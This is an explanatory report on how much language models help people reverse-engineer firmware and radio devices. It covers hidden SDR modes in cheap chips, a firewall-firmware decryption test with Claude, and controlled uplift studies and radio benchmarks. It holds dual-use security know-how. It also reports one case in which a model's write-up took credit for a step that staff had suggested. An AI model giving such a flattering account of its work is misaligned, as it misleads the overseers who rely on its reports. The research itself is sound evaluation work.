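An analyst first needs a copy of the firmware, which many manufacturers offer for download as an update. Otherwise, the analyst has to extract it from the device. Hackaday's *Reconstructing Device Firmware From SPI Reads* (2026) describes how the hardware hacker Matthew Alt did this without removing the memory chip. He used a logic analyser to record what the processor read from the chip as the device started up. His first copy had a large gap where the file system should have been, because the processor had switched to a faster connection that used two more wires.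 He had to make another recording and merge the two.

Some chips are much harder to read. Enthusiasts spent about four years trying to read the security chip in early PlayStation 2 consoles by stripping its packaging, and got only rough copies. They succeeded after a collaborator found a flaw in how the chip handled settings data, according to Engadget's *The original PlayStation 2 security chip has been reverse engineered*. Hackaday's *Laser Your Way Into Debug Mode On The RP2350* (2026) describes how a team at Ledger Donjon, a security laboratory, had to open a well-protected microcontroller and aim an infrared laser at one spot on the silicon to read a secret from it. A language model could advise on any of this work, but people would still need the physical device and, for the second attack, the laser.

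The copy is machine code, a long list of numbers that only one type of processor can run. A disassembler turns it into readable instructions, and a decompiler turns those into something closer to an ordinary programming language. Both tools need a description of the processor's instruction set, and writing one can be a research project in itself. Iooss (2021) devoted a paper, *Analyzing ARCompact Firmware with Ghidra*, to adding ARCompact support to Ghidra, a free decompiler, even though disassemblers for that instruction set already existed.

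In *No Spec, No Problem*, Aznarez and Borgogno (2026), who work for the security company Faraday, studied a processor that had no public documentation, so nobody outside the manufacturer could read its code. Their system recovered the instruction set and produced a working description for Ghidra. They say this kind of work has traditionally taken months. Two specialists designed the system, and AI drove only part of it, so the result is better evidence that models help experts than that models replace them.

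Even decompiled code is hard to follow, because it usually lacks the names that programmers gave to functions. The analyst sees a function with a meaningless label that takes a number, compares it with other numbers and writes the result somewhere. Knowing the field makes it much easier to work out what such a function does. For example, a function that treats 37, 38 and 39 differently from all smaller numbers may well be choosing a Bluetooth channel, because BLE devices announce themselves on the channels with those numbers. An analyst who doesn't already know this has to happen to look it up, whereas a language model's training data includes the Bluetooth standard and a lot of source code that does similar things.

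Naming functions suits a model well. A guide by datanoisetv recommends giving a model each small unnamed function, as both disassembly and decompiled code, and asking what it does. The analyst still has to judge which answers to trust. When Devreker analysed Espressif's closed radio library with Ghidra, he was lucky to find the original function names still inside it.

The volume of work also favours using a model. This Week in Amateur Radio (2026) reports that Devreker's team later logged what the closed library does when it switches the radio on, and counted 53,286 hardware accesses. Sending a packet takes about ten accesses. At ten seconds per access, a person would need 148 hours to read the log once.

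Some owners now delegate nearly all of the reverse engineering to an AI agent, rather than asking a model about one function at a time. *Everything I own, owned* describes an owner who gave an agent the firmware for various personal gadgets, with the gadgets plugged in, and told it to "exhaustively document and cross-validate the entire firmware". The instructions included finding hidden functions and working out how each device checks its updates, and they allowed the agent to interact with the hardware only in ways that wouldn't change it. The owner still supplied the firmware and the devices, and the list of goals shows that they had a good idea of what there was to find.

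### Radio chips that turned out to be SDRs

A digital radio chip must convert the incoming wave into samples before decoding it. The samples normally stay inside the chip, but manufacturers need to see them for debugging and calibration. Some chips therefore have an undocumented mode that outputs the samples, and anyone who finds it can use the chip as a software-defined radio (SDR).

People had obtained raw samples from ordinary Wi-Fi chips before. The student thesis *Unlocking Apple's Auto Unlock* (2021) did it by modifying a chip's firmware. But in October 2026, hobbyists found modes that output raw samples in several very common chips within about two weeks.

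| Reported in 2026 | Chip | What people did | Known use of a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October | ESP32 | Two parties independently found a mode that outputs raw samples | None reported |
| About a week later | ESP32 | Several hobbyists made it transmit | Claude wrote much of one project's code |
| 12 October | MediaTek MT7996, in a Wi-Fi router | One of the ESP32 finders streamed raw samples from it | None reported |
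| 15 October | Semtech LR2021 | Samuel Reynolds received and transmitted raw signals | None reported |
| 18 October | MediaTek MT7921AU, in Wi-Fi adapters | Two projects independently wrote SDR drivers | None reported |
| 7 November | Semtech LR2021 | Alex Beale reverse-engineered its hidden microcontroller | Yes, but which model is not public |

The two parties in the first row were Espargos, a project that builds on ESP32 chips, and a Reddit user called h0m3us3r. Hackaday's first report on their work doesn't mention a language model, but they may still have used one, since hobbyists don't have to disclose it and reporters don't always ask.

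The evidence is clearer for the software that followed. The RTL-SDR Blog, a news site for radio hobbyists, adds a note when a project's author acknowledges using AI. A radio amateur named Jochen, apparently one of the people who first made the ESP32 transmit, told the site that Claude had written much of his code and documentation. Another hobbyist, Jordan, built a Wi-Fi jamming detector and said that Claude Code wrote all the firmware under his direction, while he tested the results on the hardware. The site's article on Reynolds's LR2021 work has no such note, which is weak evidence that a model didn't do much of that work.

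Outsiders can only guess whether a project used a language model if its developers don't disclose it. Hackaday's *5 GHz Drone Video, With An ESP32* (2026) describes a program that turns an ESP32 into a drone video receiver, but the article doesn't mention AI. Readers suspected that a model was involved, partly because the project's instructions for AI agents were much longer than its instructions for people.

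Hackaday found the pace incredible compared with the early days of the RTL-SDR. Models probably contributed, but they weren't the only difference. RTL-SDR enthusiasts had to write much of their software from scratch, while one of the first ESP32 transmitting projects used a standard interface and worked with many existing programs. The people who found hidden modes were also copying each other's idea, since the first announcement had shown that such modes were worth looking for.

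### The microcontroller inside the LR2021

The LR2021 is a chip for LoRa, a radio standard for sending small amounts of data over long distances with little power. Engineers usually treat a LoRa chip as a fixed component that they control from a separate processor. Beale found that this one contains its own microcontroller, whose firmware can be changed. He learned enough about it to write new firmware that lets the chip compute a live spectrum display or act as a node in a mesh network without a separate processor.

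Taken literally, Beale and Hackaday's view that this job is nearly impossible without language models is probably too strong. In *A tour of my laptop's firmware*, 8051enthusiast (2021) analysed a hidden microcontroller inside a laptop's Wi-Fi chip before language models were useful for such work, with help from a public driver whose source code named many of the chip's hardware registers. Slides from the 2024 congress of the CCC, a German hackers' association, describe researchers getting into the hidden radio core of Texas Instruments chips. The researchers could eventually replace almost all of the firmware on the processor that controls the core, although two other kinds of code in the chip looked nothing like code for an ordinary processor.

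Skilled people could evidently do this kind of work by hand. Beale may well mean that he couldn't have done it himself, or not in the time he was willing to spend. That would still be uplift, and it fits alxgmpr's experience of getting through weeks' worth of decompiled code quickly. The uplift would be easier to assess with a record of Beale's sessions, like the one for the sleep mask, but nobody has published how long he took, what he asked, or how often the model was wrong.

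### What a radio for a few dollars can do

The new SDRs have serious limits, the most important being frequency. The ESP32's radio, designed for Wi-Fi, accepts settings from 100 MHz to 6 GHz, but *ESP32 Bit Pirate 1.8 Adds Experimental SDR and Browser-Based Firmware Analysis* (Mendoza, 2026) gives a practical range of about 2.2 to 2.8 GHz. The chip's filters are probably one reason, since they suit Wi-Fi frequencies and Hackaday doubts they would work well far below them. Some newer versions also cover the 5 GHz band. These frequencies include those used by Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and many drones, but not the 433 MHz used by the Lutron remote.

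A converter can get round this by mixing the incoming signal with a steady tone, which shifts the signal to the sum of the two frequencies. Zoltan Doczi mixed a broadcast station at 90.9 MHz with a tone at 2,259.1 MHz, so that it appeared at 2,350 MHz, where his ESP32 could receive it. Hackaday's *So You Want To Make Your SDR Work On Other Frequencies* (2026) explains that a usable converter also needs filters on both sides to keep out unwanted signals. Building one therefore takes some electronics knowledge, even for someone using a cheap SDR.

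The LR2021 covers a more useful frequency range. Semtech's datasheet for the chip, *LR2021/LR2022/LR2012* (2026), specifies 150 to 960 MHz and 1.5 to 2.5 GHz, and Reynolds has received signals from 100 MHz to 2.74 GHz without a converter. He estimates that the parts for a receiver cost about $28. Finished products can have a narrower range than the chip. *LILYGO Updates T-Beam 1W With Fourth-Generation Semtech LR2021 LoRa Radio* (Mendoza, 2026) describes a $56.41 board that its maker lists only for 830 to 945 MHz.

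Bandwidth is the next problem. The ESP32 takes 80 million samples a second but can't pass them to a computer that fast, so a continuous recording drops to between 250,000 and 333,000 samples a second. The LR2021 also records at most 250,000. At that rate, a signal from the garden-gate remote, which sends 2,500 symbols a second, would still get 100 samples per symbol, which is plenty. But the recording would cover only about 250 kHz of spectrum, and an ordinary Wi-Fi channel is 80 times wider. The MediaTek adapters capture much more. Hackaday's *Turning A Wi-Fi Adapter Into An SDR* (2026) reports that one driver streams 40 million samples a second to the computer, and the other covers up to 80 MHz at once.

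Transmitting is less developed. Jochen's ESP32 transmitter can't accept arbitrary samples, so his software takes a test tone built into the chip and adjusts its frequency and strength 40,000 times a second. He tested it on a single board and didn't calibrate its power or measure how much it transmits at unintended frequencies. Hackaday's *ESP Microcontrollers As Analog Radios* (2026) points out that these chips transmit only at low power. An attacker would have to stay close to the target or add an amplifier.

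The lower price alone probably doesn't make attacks much easier. The RTL-SDR and the Lutron hobbyist's transmitter were already cheap, and saving another $10 won't create many new attackers. The bigger change is that an ESP32 board can, within its limits, both transmit and reach the 2.4 GHz band for around $7 to $10. SDRs that do both have usually cost a hundred dollars or more.

The new hardware also makes it harder to measure what language models contribute, because if more people start attacking wireless devices in 2027, they will have had both better models and cheaper radios. But equipment was rarely the main obstacle for people who could already afford the older kind, so expertise, access and motive may explain more about which of them attack.

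### An encrypted firewall image

Manufacturers of network equipment often encrypt their firmware to keep outsiders from studying it. A senior researcher at the security firm Bishop Fox broke the encryption on firmware from the firewall maker SonicWall. Bishop Fox's *Cracking Firmware with Claude* describes a later test of how much of that work a language model could repeat.

The staff gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a 119.8-megabyte encrypted image for a virtual firewall, which runs as software on an ordinary server. They also provided the decrypted file system of a different version, copied from a running system. The model worked in Claude Code and could use a commercial decompiler. The staff told it to decrypt the image but didn't explain how the format worked, where the key was or how the two inputs were related.

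The model worked out the structure of the encrypted file from its raw bytes. It then read the decompiled management software and found that the key was stored in a separate key-management program on the firewall. SonicWall's developers had left the means of unlocking that program on the same machine, apparently because they considered it a trusted environment. Without help, the model correctly rebuilt the program's master key, a calculation in which one wrong constant produces a wrong result without any warning. It eventually recovered the private key and decrypted the whole image.

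The model got stuck twice. First, it repeatedly failed to reimplement the key-management program's internal encryption, until the staff suggested running the original program instead, which it did competently. Later, it had the correct private key but couldn't make it work. A staff member asked whether it had tried a different setting for one part of the calculation. It hadn't, and changing the setting solved the problem.

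Bishop Fox describes the model as having "senior-level skill, junior-level autonomy", meaning that it had all the knowledge it needed but couldn't recognize when to abandon an approach. The firm estimates that a job that used to take a senior researcher several days now takes a few sessions of light supervision.

Both hints were short, but a beginner might not have been able to give them. The first required noticing that the model was repeating itself without making progress, which its output did not acknowledge. The second required knowing that this type of encryption has an adjustable part. Hatzistamou needed no such knowledge to control his sleep mask, probably because the mask had nothing comparable to the firewall's several layers of encryption.

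The experiment was also easier than original research in some ways. The staff knew that a solution existed, and they supplied the decrypted file system, without which they say the task would have been impossible. They argue that a motivated attacker would obtain a decrypted copy early on, which is plausible for a product that anyone can buy and run. The firm says the model had no prior knowledge of the format, but the firm had documented its researcher's original work, which could have been in the model's training data if it was public early enough. The model had difficulty with the key-management program for a long time, which suggests that it wasn't recalling the answer.

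Bishop Fox has an interest in the result because it sells security testing, including an AI-powered service. It is fairly open about the help it gave, but its account isn't quite consistent. In one passage it says the model succeeded after "one human question", while in others it describes both hints. The firm also published the model's own write-up, which presents running the original program as the model's idea, though staff say they suggested it. Anyone who read only that write-up would credit the model with the most important decision in the project, which is a reason for caution about any success story that a model helped to write.

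Decrypting an image lets a researcher or an attacker start looking for flaws in the code. Finding an exploitable flaw is a separate job, so decryption alone doesn't compromise anyone's firewall. The virtual firewall has no radio, so the experiment is relevant to wireless devices mainly because a router or access point with encrypted firmware presents the same first obstacle.

Anthropic has released considerably stronger models since Sonnet 4.5. Bishop Fox thinks newer ones would be unlikely to need the second hint, which a model could work out by trying a handful of common settings. It is less clear whether they would have given up on the failing approach on their own. Repeating the experiment with a newer model would be a fairly easy way to find out, but the firm doesn't appear to have published such a test.

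## Comparisons of people working on hardware with and without a model

Neither Alex Beale nor Bishop Fox made the comparison needed to show how much language models helped them, though their accounts may well be right. To measure how much a model helps, researchers have to give similar people the same task, withhold the model from some of them, and decide in advance what counts as success.

Suppose 30 out of 100 people with a model open a test lock, and 20 out of 100 people without one do. The uplift is 10 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. Someone who heard only from the first group would hear of 30 successes with AI, although about 20 of those people would probably have succeeded without the model.

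A single story can still prove that something is possible. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a cybersecurity reporter with no coding experience, describes finding a real flaw in a WordPress plugin with more than 40,000 installations. It took him six hours with two free models. His story has no comparison, such as a second reporter spending six hours on the same plugin with only a search engine, so it can't show how much the models helped.

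Comparing large numbers of people doesn't help much if they chose whether to use a model. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a hacking contest in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 didn't. The AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks, though the weaker ones were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without AI. The article mentions no random assignment, and teams that set up AI agents for a contest may be unusually keen or skilled. Assigning the model at random removes that problem if the group is large enough.

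### Eight people and a robot dog

The best-known comparison involving hardware, Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), had only eight participants. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly split eight of its own researchers and engineers, none with extensive experience of robots, into two teams of four. Both teams had a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, and only one could use Claude. The teams first drove the robot with the manufacturer's controller to get a feel for it. Next, they had to connect their own computers to the robot, read data from its camera and its lidar (a sensor that maps the surroundings with laser light), and write a program to steer it to the ball. Finally, they had to make the robot find and fetch the ball by itself.

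The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got its robot to retrieve the ball autonomously, although the Claude team's robot could find the ball, walk to it and push it around.

Most of the Claude team's advantage came in connecting to the robot. There were several ways to do this, and some of the information online was inaccurate. The Claude team explored the options faster and wasn't misled. The team without Claude believed an incorrect claim and discarded the easiest method early on. They still had no connection by lunch, and the organisers gave them a hint after watching them struggle for a long time. One member then spent much of the day trying to get usable data from the lidar and succeeded only near the end.

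Once it had a video feed, the team without Claude did some things faster. It finished its control program sooner, though the program was harder to use because it showed the operator occasional still images instead of live video. It also worked out sooner how to track the robot's position. The Claude team had nearly solved that problem in about the same time, but its plot had the coordinates flipped. The team switched to a different approach, which failed, and only later went back and corrected the original.

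The results are suggestive, but there were only two teams. Members of a team share their discoveries and dead ends, so eight people working in two groups provide little more information than two people working alone. If someone on the unaided team had happened to try the easy connection method first, much of the gap might have disappeared. However, the hint may have narrowed the gap, since without it the unaided team might have completed far fewer tasks.

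Anthropic also points out that its staff use Claude every day. Some of those who had to work without it felt their coding skills had weakened. The difference between the teams would probably have been smaller among people who had never relied on a model, because they would have been less disoriented without one and would have needed longer to learn to use one.

### The same robot without the people

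Before the 2025 experiment, Anthropic checked whether Claude Opus 4.1, its best model at the time, could do the tasks alone. It couldn't, and like the team without Claude, it got stuck connecting to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a second phase in which Claude Opus 4.7 attempted most of the same tasks. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, approved the model's commands and told it when to go on to the next task, and the model did the rest.

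| | Four tasks that both teams completed | Those four and a fifth | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | Not completed | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 264 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone (three trials) | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 12 minutes 7 seconds | 1,045 |

The model was therefore about 19 times faster than the better team on the four shared tasks, and about 22 times faster on all five. Much of its code worked on the first try. Its times varied little between trials, except that it took much longer to detect the ball in one trial, probably because it chose an outdated algorithm.

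The model failed at the same point as the people had. It could position the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the start, but couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. People using the controller by hand had managed this after some practice, by watching the ball drift and correcting their next push. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that fetched the ball autonomously, and Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably do the same with more time and better supporting software.

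Phase two didn't measure uplift, because no new people took part, but it makes the earlier result look dated for tasks like these. In 2025 it was useful to ask how much a model could help someone trying to connect to a robot, but by June 2026 someone who could plug in a laptop and describe the goal could leave most of the programming to the model.

### A documented robot and an undocumented radio

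The robot dog was an off-the-shelf product that its makers intended people to connect to. The correct method was on the internet along with some incorrect ones, so the hard part was choosing between them. A model trained on a lot of technical documentation should be good at that. Some radio work is similar, such as getting a new SDR running, finding the right driver, or decoding a device that hobbyists have already written about. Project Fetch is fairly good evidence that models help with these jobs.

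Project Fetch is much weaker evidence about a private protocol that nobody has described. The analyst has to infer the rules from recordings, and there is no correct method to find online. Feedback is also less clear. In Project Fetch, a picture appeared when the robot's camera connected, but a receiver may ignore a wrong message. The study has even less bearing on protocols that rely on secret keys, because the robot's makers weren't trying to keep its owner out.

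Semgrep's blog post describes a project that falls between these two cases. Its author used Google's Gemini to build a weather station that receives readings from cheap 433 MHz sensors. Open-source software already contained decoding logic that the model could match and rewrite for a small Wi-Fi chip. The model produced a prototype within a few prompts, but when the decoding failed, it confidently gave a wrong explanation, then another after seeing new output. It reached a working version after many rounds, and a developer had to explain why its output was wrong. One sensor still reported wildly inaccurate temperatures because of a hardware fault. That fault would have been harder to tell from a decoding mistake if the sensor had been undocumented.

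The model's failure with the ball may matter less for radio than it seems. Choosing an SDR's gain also involves making a change, observing the result and correcting it, but software can set the gain and measure the effect within a fraction of a second, and a recording stays the same between attempts. Moving an antenna or attaching wires to a circuit board is closer to what the robot couldn't do, but a person would normally do that anyway.

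### Whether experts gain more than novices

A model that mainly helps experts would make existing attackers faster without creating many new ones. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is the largest relevant study. It covers about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude used each transcript to rate how much the user seemed to know about the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude Code to check, and whether the user tended to correct Claude Code or the other way around.

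The strictest measure was verified success, which required hard evidence such as passing tests. Novices reached it in 15% of sessions, and users at intermediate level or above in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, 4% of novices still reached verified success, compared with 15% of experts. Novices also abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without writing any code, while everyone else abandoned 5% to 7%. The sessions compared involved the same kind of work and had similar estimated value, so the differences don't simply reflect experts choosing different tasks.

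Knowing the subject mattered more than being a programmer. People in software jobs reached verified success in 34% of sessions that produced code, and people in other jobs in 29%. This suggests that an amateur radio operator who can't program may benefit more from a model than a web developer who has never looked at a spectrogram. The large difference between novices and intermediates suggests that people can get most of the benefit with a working knowledge of the subject.

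However, the study can't show who gains more from the model, because everyone in it had one. Suppose Claude raised experts' success rate from 25% to 33% and novices' from 1% to 15%. Experts would still do better, but novices would have gained 14 percentage points and experts only 8. The ratings may also exaggerate the gap between experts and novices. When a session goes badly and Claude keeps correcting the user, the user looks less expert partly for that reason. Novices may also be less likely to run the tests that count as hard evidence. On a looser measure that includes partial success, the gap was smaller, at 77% for novices against 91% to 92% for the others.

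Two randomised studies that did withhold the model suggest that novices gain more. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) had 24 novices and 24 experts each reverse-engineer two small programs, with a model available for one of the programs, chosen at random. One program was a server with a custom protocol that combined encoding, compression and encryption, which is close to the software half of a radio project. The researchers scored each person's written explanation out of eight and divided the score by the minutes spent. With a model, novices' average rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute (an increase of about 98% before rounding) and was statistically indistinguishable from the experts' rate. Experts' average rate barely improved with a model.

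The size of the novices' gain is uncertain, because another passage in the paper gives their unaided rate as 0.06, which would imply a much smaller improvement. The rate can also rise if people finish sooner without understanding any more. Experts using the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, spent less time on four functions that implemented well-known algorithms, but more on two that were specific to the program. Three participants reported a nonexistent memory flaw that a model had suggested.

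*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, run for the UK's AI Security Institute. It gave 157 people three simulated attacks on computer networks and software, and half could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Access to a model raised completion of the easiest attack by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. But most of the differences were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without a model. Novices benefited most on the first questions of each attack, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as help with getting started.

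Both trials used models that are now old, and newer ones have since done much of the same work alone. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave Basque's two programs to nine models. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 understood both about as well as the top human analysts, within a margin of one point out of seven. But each program had fewer than 500 lines, and many real ones are too large for a model to read at once. Four weeks after the earlier trial came out, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, that Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6 solved each of the trial's challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge.

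### Physical work and the missing radio study

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study in 2025 or 2026 that compares people attacking radio protocols, embedded devices or hardware security with and without a model. The closest work on electronics seems to be *WIP* (2026), which followed one student as he debugged circuits with a language model. The model gave accurate information about components but got the physical circuit wrong until he corrected it. The researchers plan a controlled study in which several students get circuits with deliberate faults.

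Studies in biology give a better idea of how models might affect novices' work with their hands. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete procedures that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with models, 5.2% finished the core procedures, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The model group got further through the steps, and more of them grew cells successfully (68.8% against 55.3%), though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that models made novices about four times as accurate on biology problems they could solve at a computer.

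Radio lies somewhere between the two. Most of the work is done on a computer, and a recording can be repeated almost immediately, whereas a failed cell culture can set the work back by days. Models should therefore probably help more with radio than they did in the laboratory, but a badly placed antenna or a loose wire could still stop a beginner.

### A trial for radio

A useful trial would recruit complete beginners and people who can program but have never worked with radio, and randomly assign people from each category to three groups. Everyone would get the same SDR, transmitter, computer and free analysis software, and basic training in safety and practice with language models. The control group could use the ordinary internet, with AI blocked on their computers and on the network, as in Hong and colleagues' trial. The second group would also have a chatbot. The third would have an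 agent that could operate the radio and press the remote's buttons, like the one on the Lutron hobbyist's bench. Without the third group, the trial might only measure a way of using models that is already out of date.

The target should be a lamp and remote built for the trial, with an invented protocol, so that neither the internet nor a model's training data contains the answer. The researchers could make two versions. The first would accept any correctly formed message with a fresh counter. The second would also require a keyed tag, with the key stored in a chip that participants could read only by opening the remote. If models helped greatly with the first version and hardly at all with the second, physical access to the remote would be the main obstacle left. Using this lamp in a shielded room would also avoid teaching anyone to attack a real product.

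Success should mean setting the lamp to a brightness that the remote has no button for, since a participant could otherwise succeed by replaying a recording. The lamp could log this automatically, so that a participant's group couldn't influence the scoring. The researchers should also record when each person first gets a clean capture, the right modulation, reliable bits, the message layout and a valid checksum, which would show where people get stuck. Any hints should follow a schedule fixed in advance and go to every group, to avoid the problem in Project Fetch.

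The number of participants depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. If a proportion p₁ of the control group succeeds and p₂ of a model group does, with average p, each group needs roughly

n = [1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 20% to 40% takes just over 80 people per group. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, also a doubling, takes about 435. Hong and colleagues had fewer than 80 per group and completion rates near 6%, so they could easily have missed a doubling. The radio researchers should therefore pilot the task and adjust it until about a fifth of people without a model can finish.

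Comparing beginners with programmers would require even more people, and a trial this size could take months. The researchers should keep the lamps and the scoring software so that they can test new models on the same task, first on their own and then with a new group of people.

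## How well models handle radio signals themselves

Researchers have already tested models on radio tasks without the human participants that a full trial would need. A model can know a lot about radio because textbooks, standards and forum posts discuss it at length, but interpreting or producing an actual signal is a different skill, which a model may not learn from text.

*From Intent to Air* (Lei, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.7-Max, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, on both its knowledge of radio and its ability to generate signals. The model correctly answered 87% of 1,000 questions about protocols, signal processing, communication theory and hardware limits. When it was asked to write software to transmit particular Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals, ordinary receivers could decode the signals about 1% of the time.

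### Getting a recording into a language model

A language model processes tokens, which are small units of text or image. Someone with an I/Q recording can paste in the numbers, give the model a picture of the signal, or have the model write a program that analyses the file.

Pasting in the numbers quickly becomes impractical. One press of the invented gate remote produced 9,600 I/Q pairs. At ten tokens per pair, that is 96,000 tokens for less than a hundredth of a second of radio, and the model still has to do arithmetic on the numbers. In *LoopHIL*, Shah, Sara and colleagues (2026) built a radio test bench that gives models finished measurements, such as a frequency or a bit rate, because models struggle with long lists of samples. *LEMMO* (2026) describes a specialised language model that works directly from long I/Q recordings, but an ordinary chatbot can't do this.

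The picture is usually a spectrogram. Software cuts the recording into short windows, calculates how much energy each window contains at each frequency, and shows the result as colours. This makes the data much smaller but discards the signal's phase. The window length also limits how much detail the picture can show. RF-GPT, for example, uses windows of 512 samples. The gate remote's symbols last 400 samples, so its 24-bit message would fill fewer than 19 windows, and the picture couldn't show each bit separately. Shorter windows would help, but choosing them requires a rough idea of the symbol length.

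A program can work with the original samples. The model might write one that calculates the strength of all 9,600 pairs and prints the length of every pulse. The model then needs to read only the printout, where the shortest pulse is 400 samples long. Code can succeed when pictures fail, probably because the model doesn't have to perceive the signal. It has to choose a suitable method and program it correctly, and models learn both skills from text.

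### RF-GPT and the models that couldn't read spectrograms

In *RF-GPT*, Zou, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read the pictures. They started with the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model that accepts images. Simulation software generated about 120,000 radio scenes, including signals from six standard technologies: 5G, LTE, the older 3G system UMTS, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and DVB-S2 satellite broadcasting. Because the software created the scenes, it could also supply an exact description of each one. Another language model turned these descriptions into 625,000 questions and answers for training.

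The larger version of RF-GPT identified the technology, and where relevant the direction of the link, in 99.6% of test scenes. Without the extra training, both sizes of Qwen2.5-VL scored about 5%, roughly what random guessing would achieve. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced no consistently correct answers that the automatic marking could recognise, so its failure may have been partly due to the format of its answers.

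The 99.6% score is weak evidence that RF-GPT could reverse-engineer a private protocol, because the model was choosing from a short list of public standards. People can often learn from a device's packaging whether it uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. In a harder and more relevant test, RF-GPT had to identify the modulation of two to five signals in the same scene. The larger version scored 82.4% when naming only the family of each modulation, and 47.8% when picking the exact type from 57. The general-purpose models scored at most 7% on families and close to zero on exact types. Answers with the wrong number of signals got no points, and the general-purpose models usually miscounted.

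Zou and colleagues trained an ordinary object detector, the kind of program that finds cars in photographs, on the same scenes. It beat RF-GPT at naming families, with 89.5%, but scored only 24.8% on exact types.

Some of RF-GPT's errors probably occur because its input pictures leave out phase. When naming families, it most often mistook phase-shift keying, which carries bits in the phase alone, for a scheme that uses both phase and strength. Zou and colleagues tried adding phase to the pictures, but in a short training run the smaller model's score on families fell from 63.0% to 52.5% with one way of drawing the phase and to 26.4% with another. The part of the model that processes images had learned from ordinary pictures, which contain nothing that looks like a plot of phase.

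Simulated signals are also cleaner and more predictable than real ones. In *RF-Analyzer*, Bara, Bariah and colleagues (2026) tested RF-GPT, without retraining it, on live signals from an SDR in Abu Dhabi. They captured five kinds of signal three times each and scored every answer on five basic properties, such as whether the signal was wide or narrow. RF-GPT scored 96%, against 60% for Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision and 32% for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL, which often reported no signal when one was plainly visible. When the researchers put a Bluetooth mouse in a shielding bag to make its signal faint, RF-GPT's score dropped to 40% and the other two models scored zero.

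RF-GPT was much worse at naming the signals it had found. It described an FM radio station as satellite television. In the 433 MHz band, which the Lutron remote uses, Bara and colleagues had identified pulses typical of remote controls and sensors. In the sample answer, RF-GPT called them a continuous Bluetooth signal, although Bluetooth doesn't operate in that band. The published score for this case is still five out of five, which looks generous. Bara and colleagues recommend treating the model's labels as hypotheses.

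Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the spectrogram tests on a newer general-purpose model. *Seeing Radio* (2026) reports similar failures for GPT5-nano, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, and found that showing them a few worked examples didn't help. These models were all small or fairly old by late 2026. In a blog post about RF-GPT, Zou and colleagues argue that a bigger model won't solve the problem, because the models aren't trained on radio data. That prediction is plausible, but they didn't test the bigger models it concerns.

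### Letting the model write the analysis

*EMRB* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested the code-based route with much newer models. It gave 14 models 200 problems, each with a file of I/Q samples and questions about it. The models could write and run Python and had up to 15 turns to answer. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 78.9%, followed by Grok-4.5 at 77.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 70.3%. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model, scored lowest at 24.1%.

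| Type of problem | Average of 14 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Basic measurement | 84.9% | 95.8% |
| Choosing a signal-processing method | 72.3% | 88.7% |
| Applying communication theory | 68.7% | 93.2% |
| Analysing three to five signals together | 53.1% | 84.8% |
| Designing a system around the signals | 21.2% | 39.8% |

These scores can't be compared directly with the spectrogram scores, because the models, signals and questions all differ. But they are strong evidence that general-purpose models have some ability to work with raw radio data.

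The models often measured several signals accurately but mixed up which measurement belonged to which signal, or made an early mistake and carried it through every later calculation. They rarely failed because they lacked a formula. These errors matter less for a gate remote held next to the antenna, which is usually the strongest signal in its band, than for a drone's control link, which may share its band with a dozen Wi-Fi networks.

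A simple routine prevented many of the errors. Zhang and colleagues wrote a fixed script that maps which parts of the spectrum are busy, gave the model this map before it started, and had the model check its answers at the end. This raised the score of Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, from 57.2% to 74.8%. GPT-5.5 gained only 3.8 points. The script is public, so a person with a weaker model and no knowledge of signal processing could use it.

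The test was easier than a real project. All the signals were synthetic, and the first three types of problem came with a rough scan that gave the number of signals and their approximate frequencies. Every problem also stated what to measure, which a beginner with an unknown device would have to work out or ask the model to decide. The 11 signal types did not include on-off keying, which is common in cheap remotes and simpler than most of the types tested. Zhang and colleagues had no human experts to compare with the models.

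### From a written request to a real transmission

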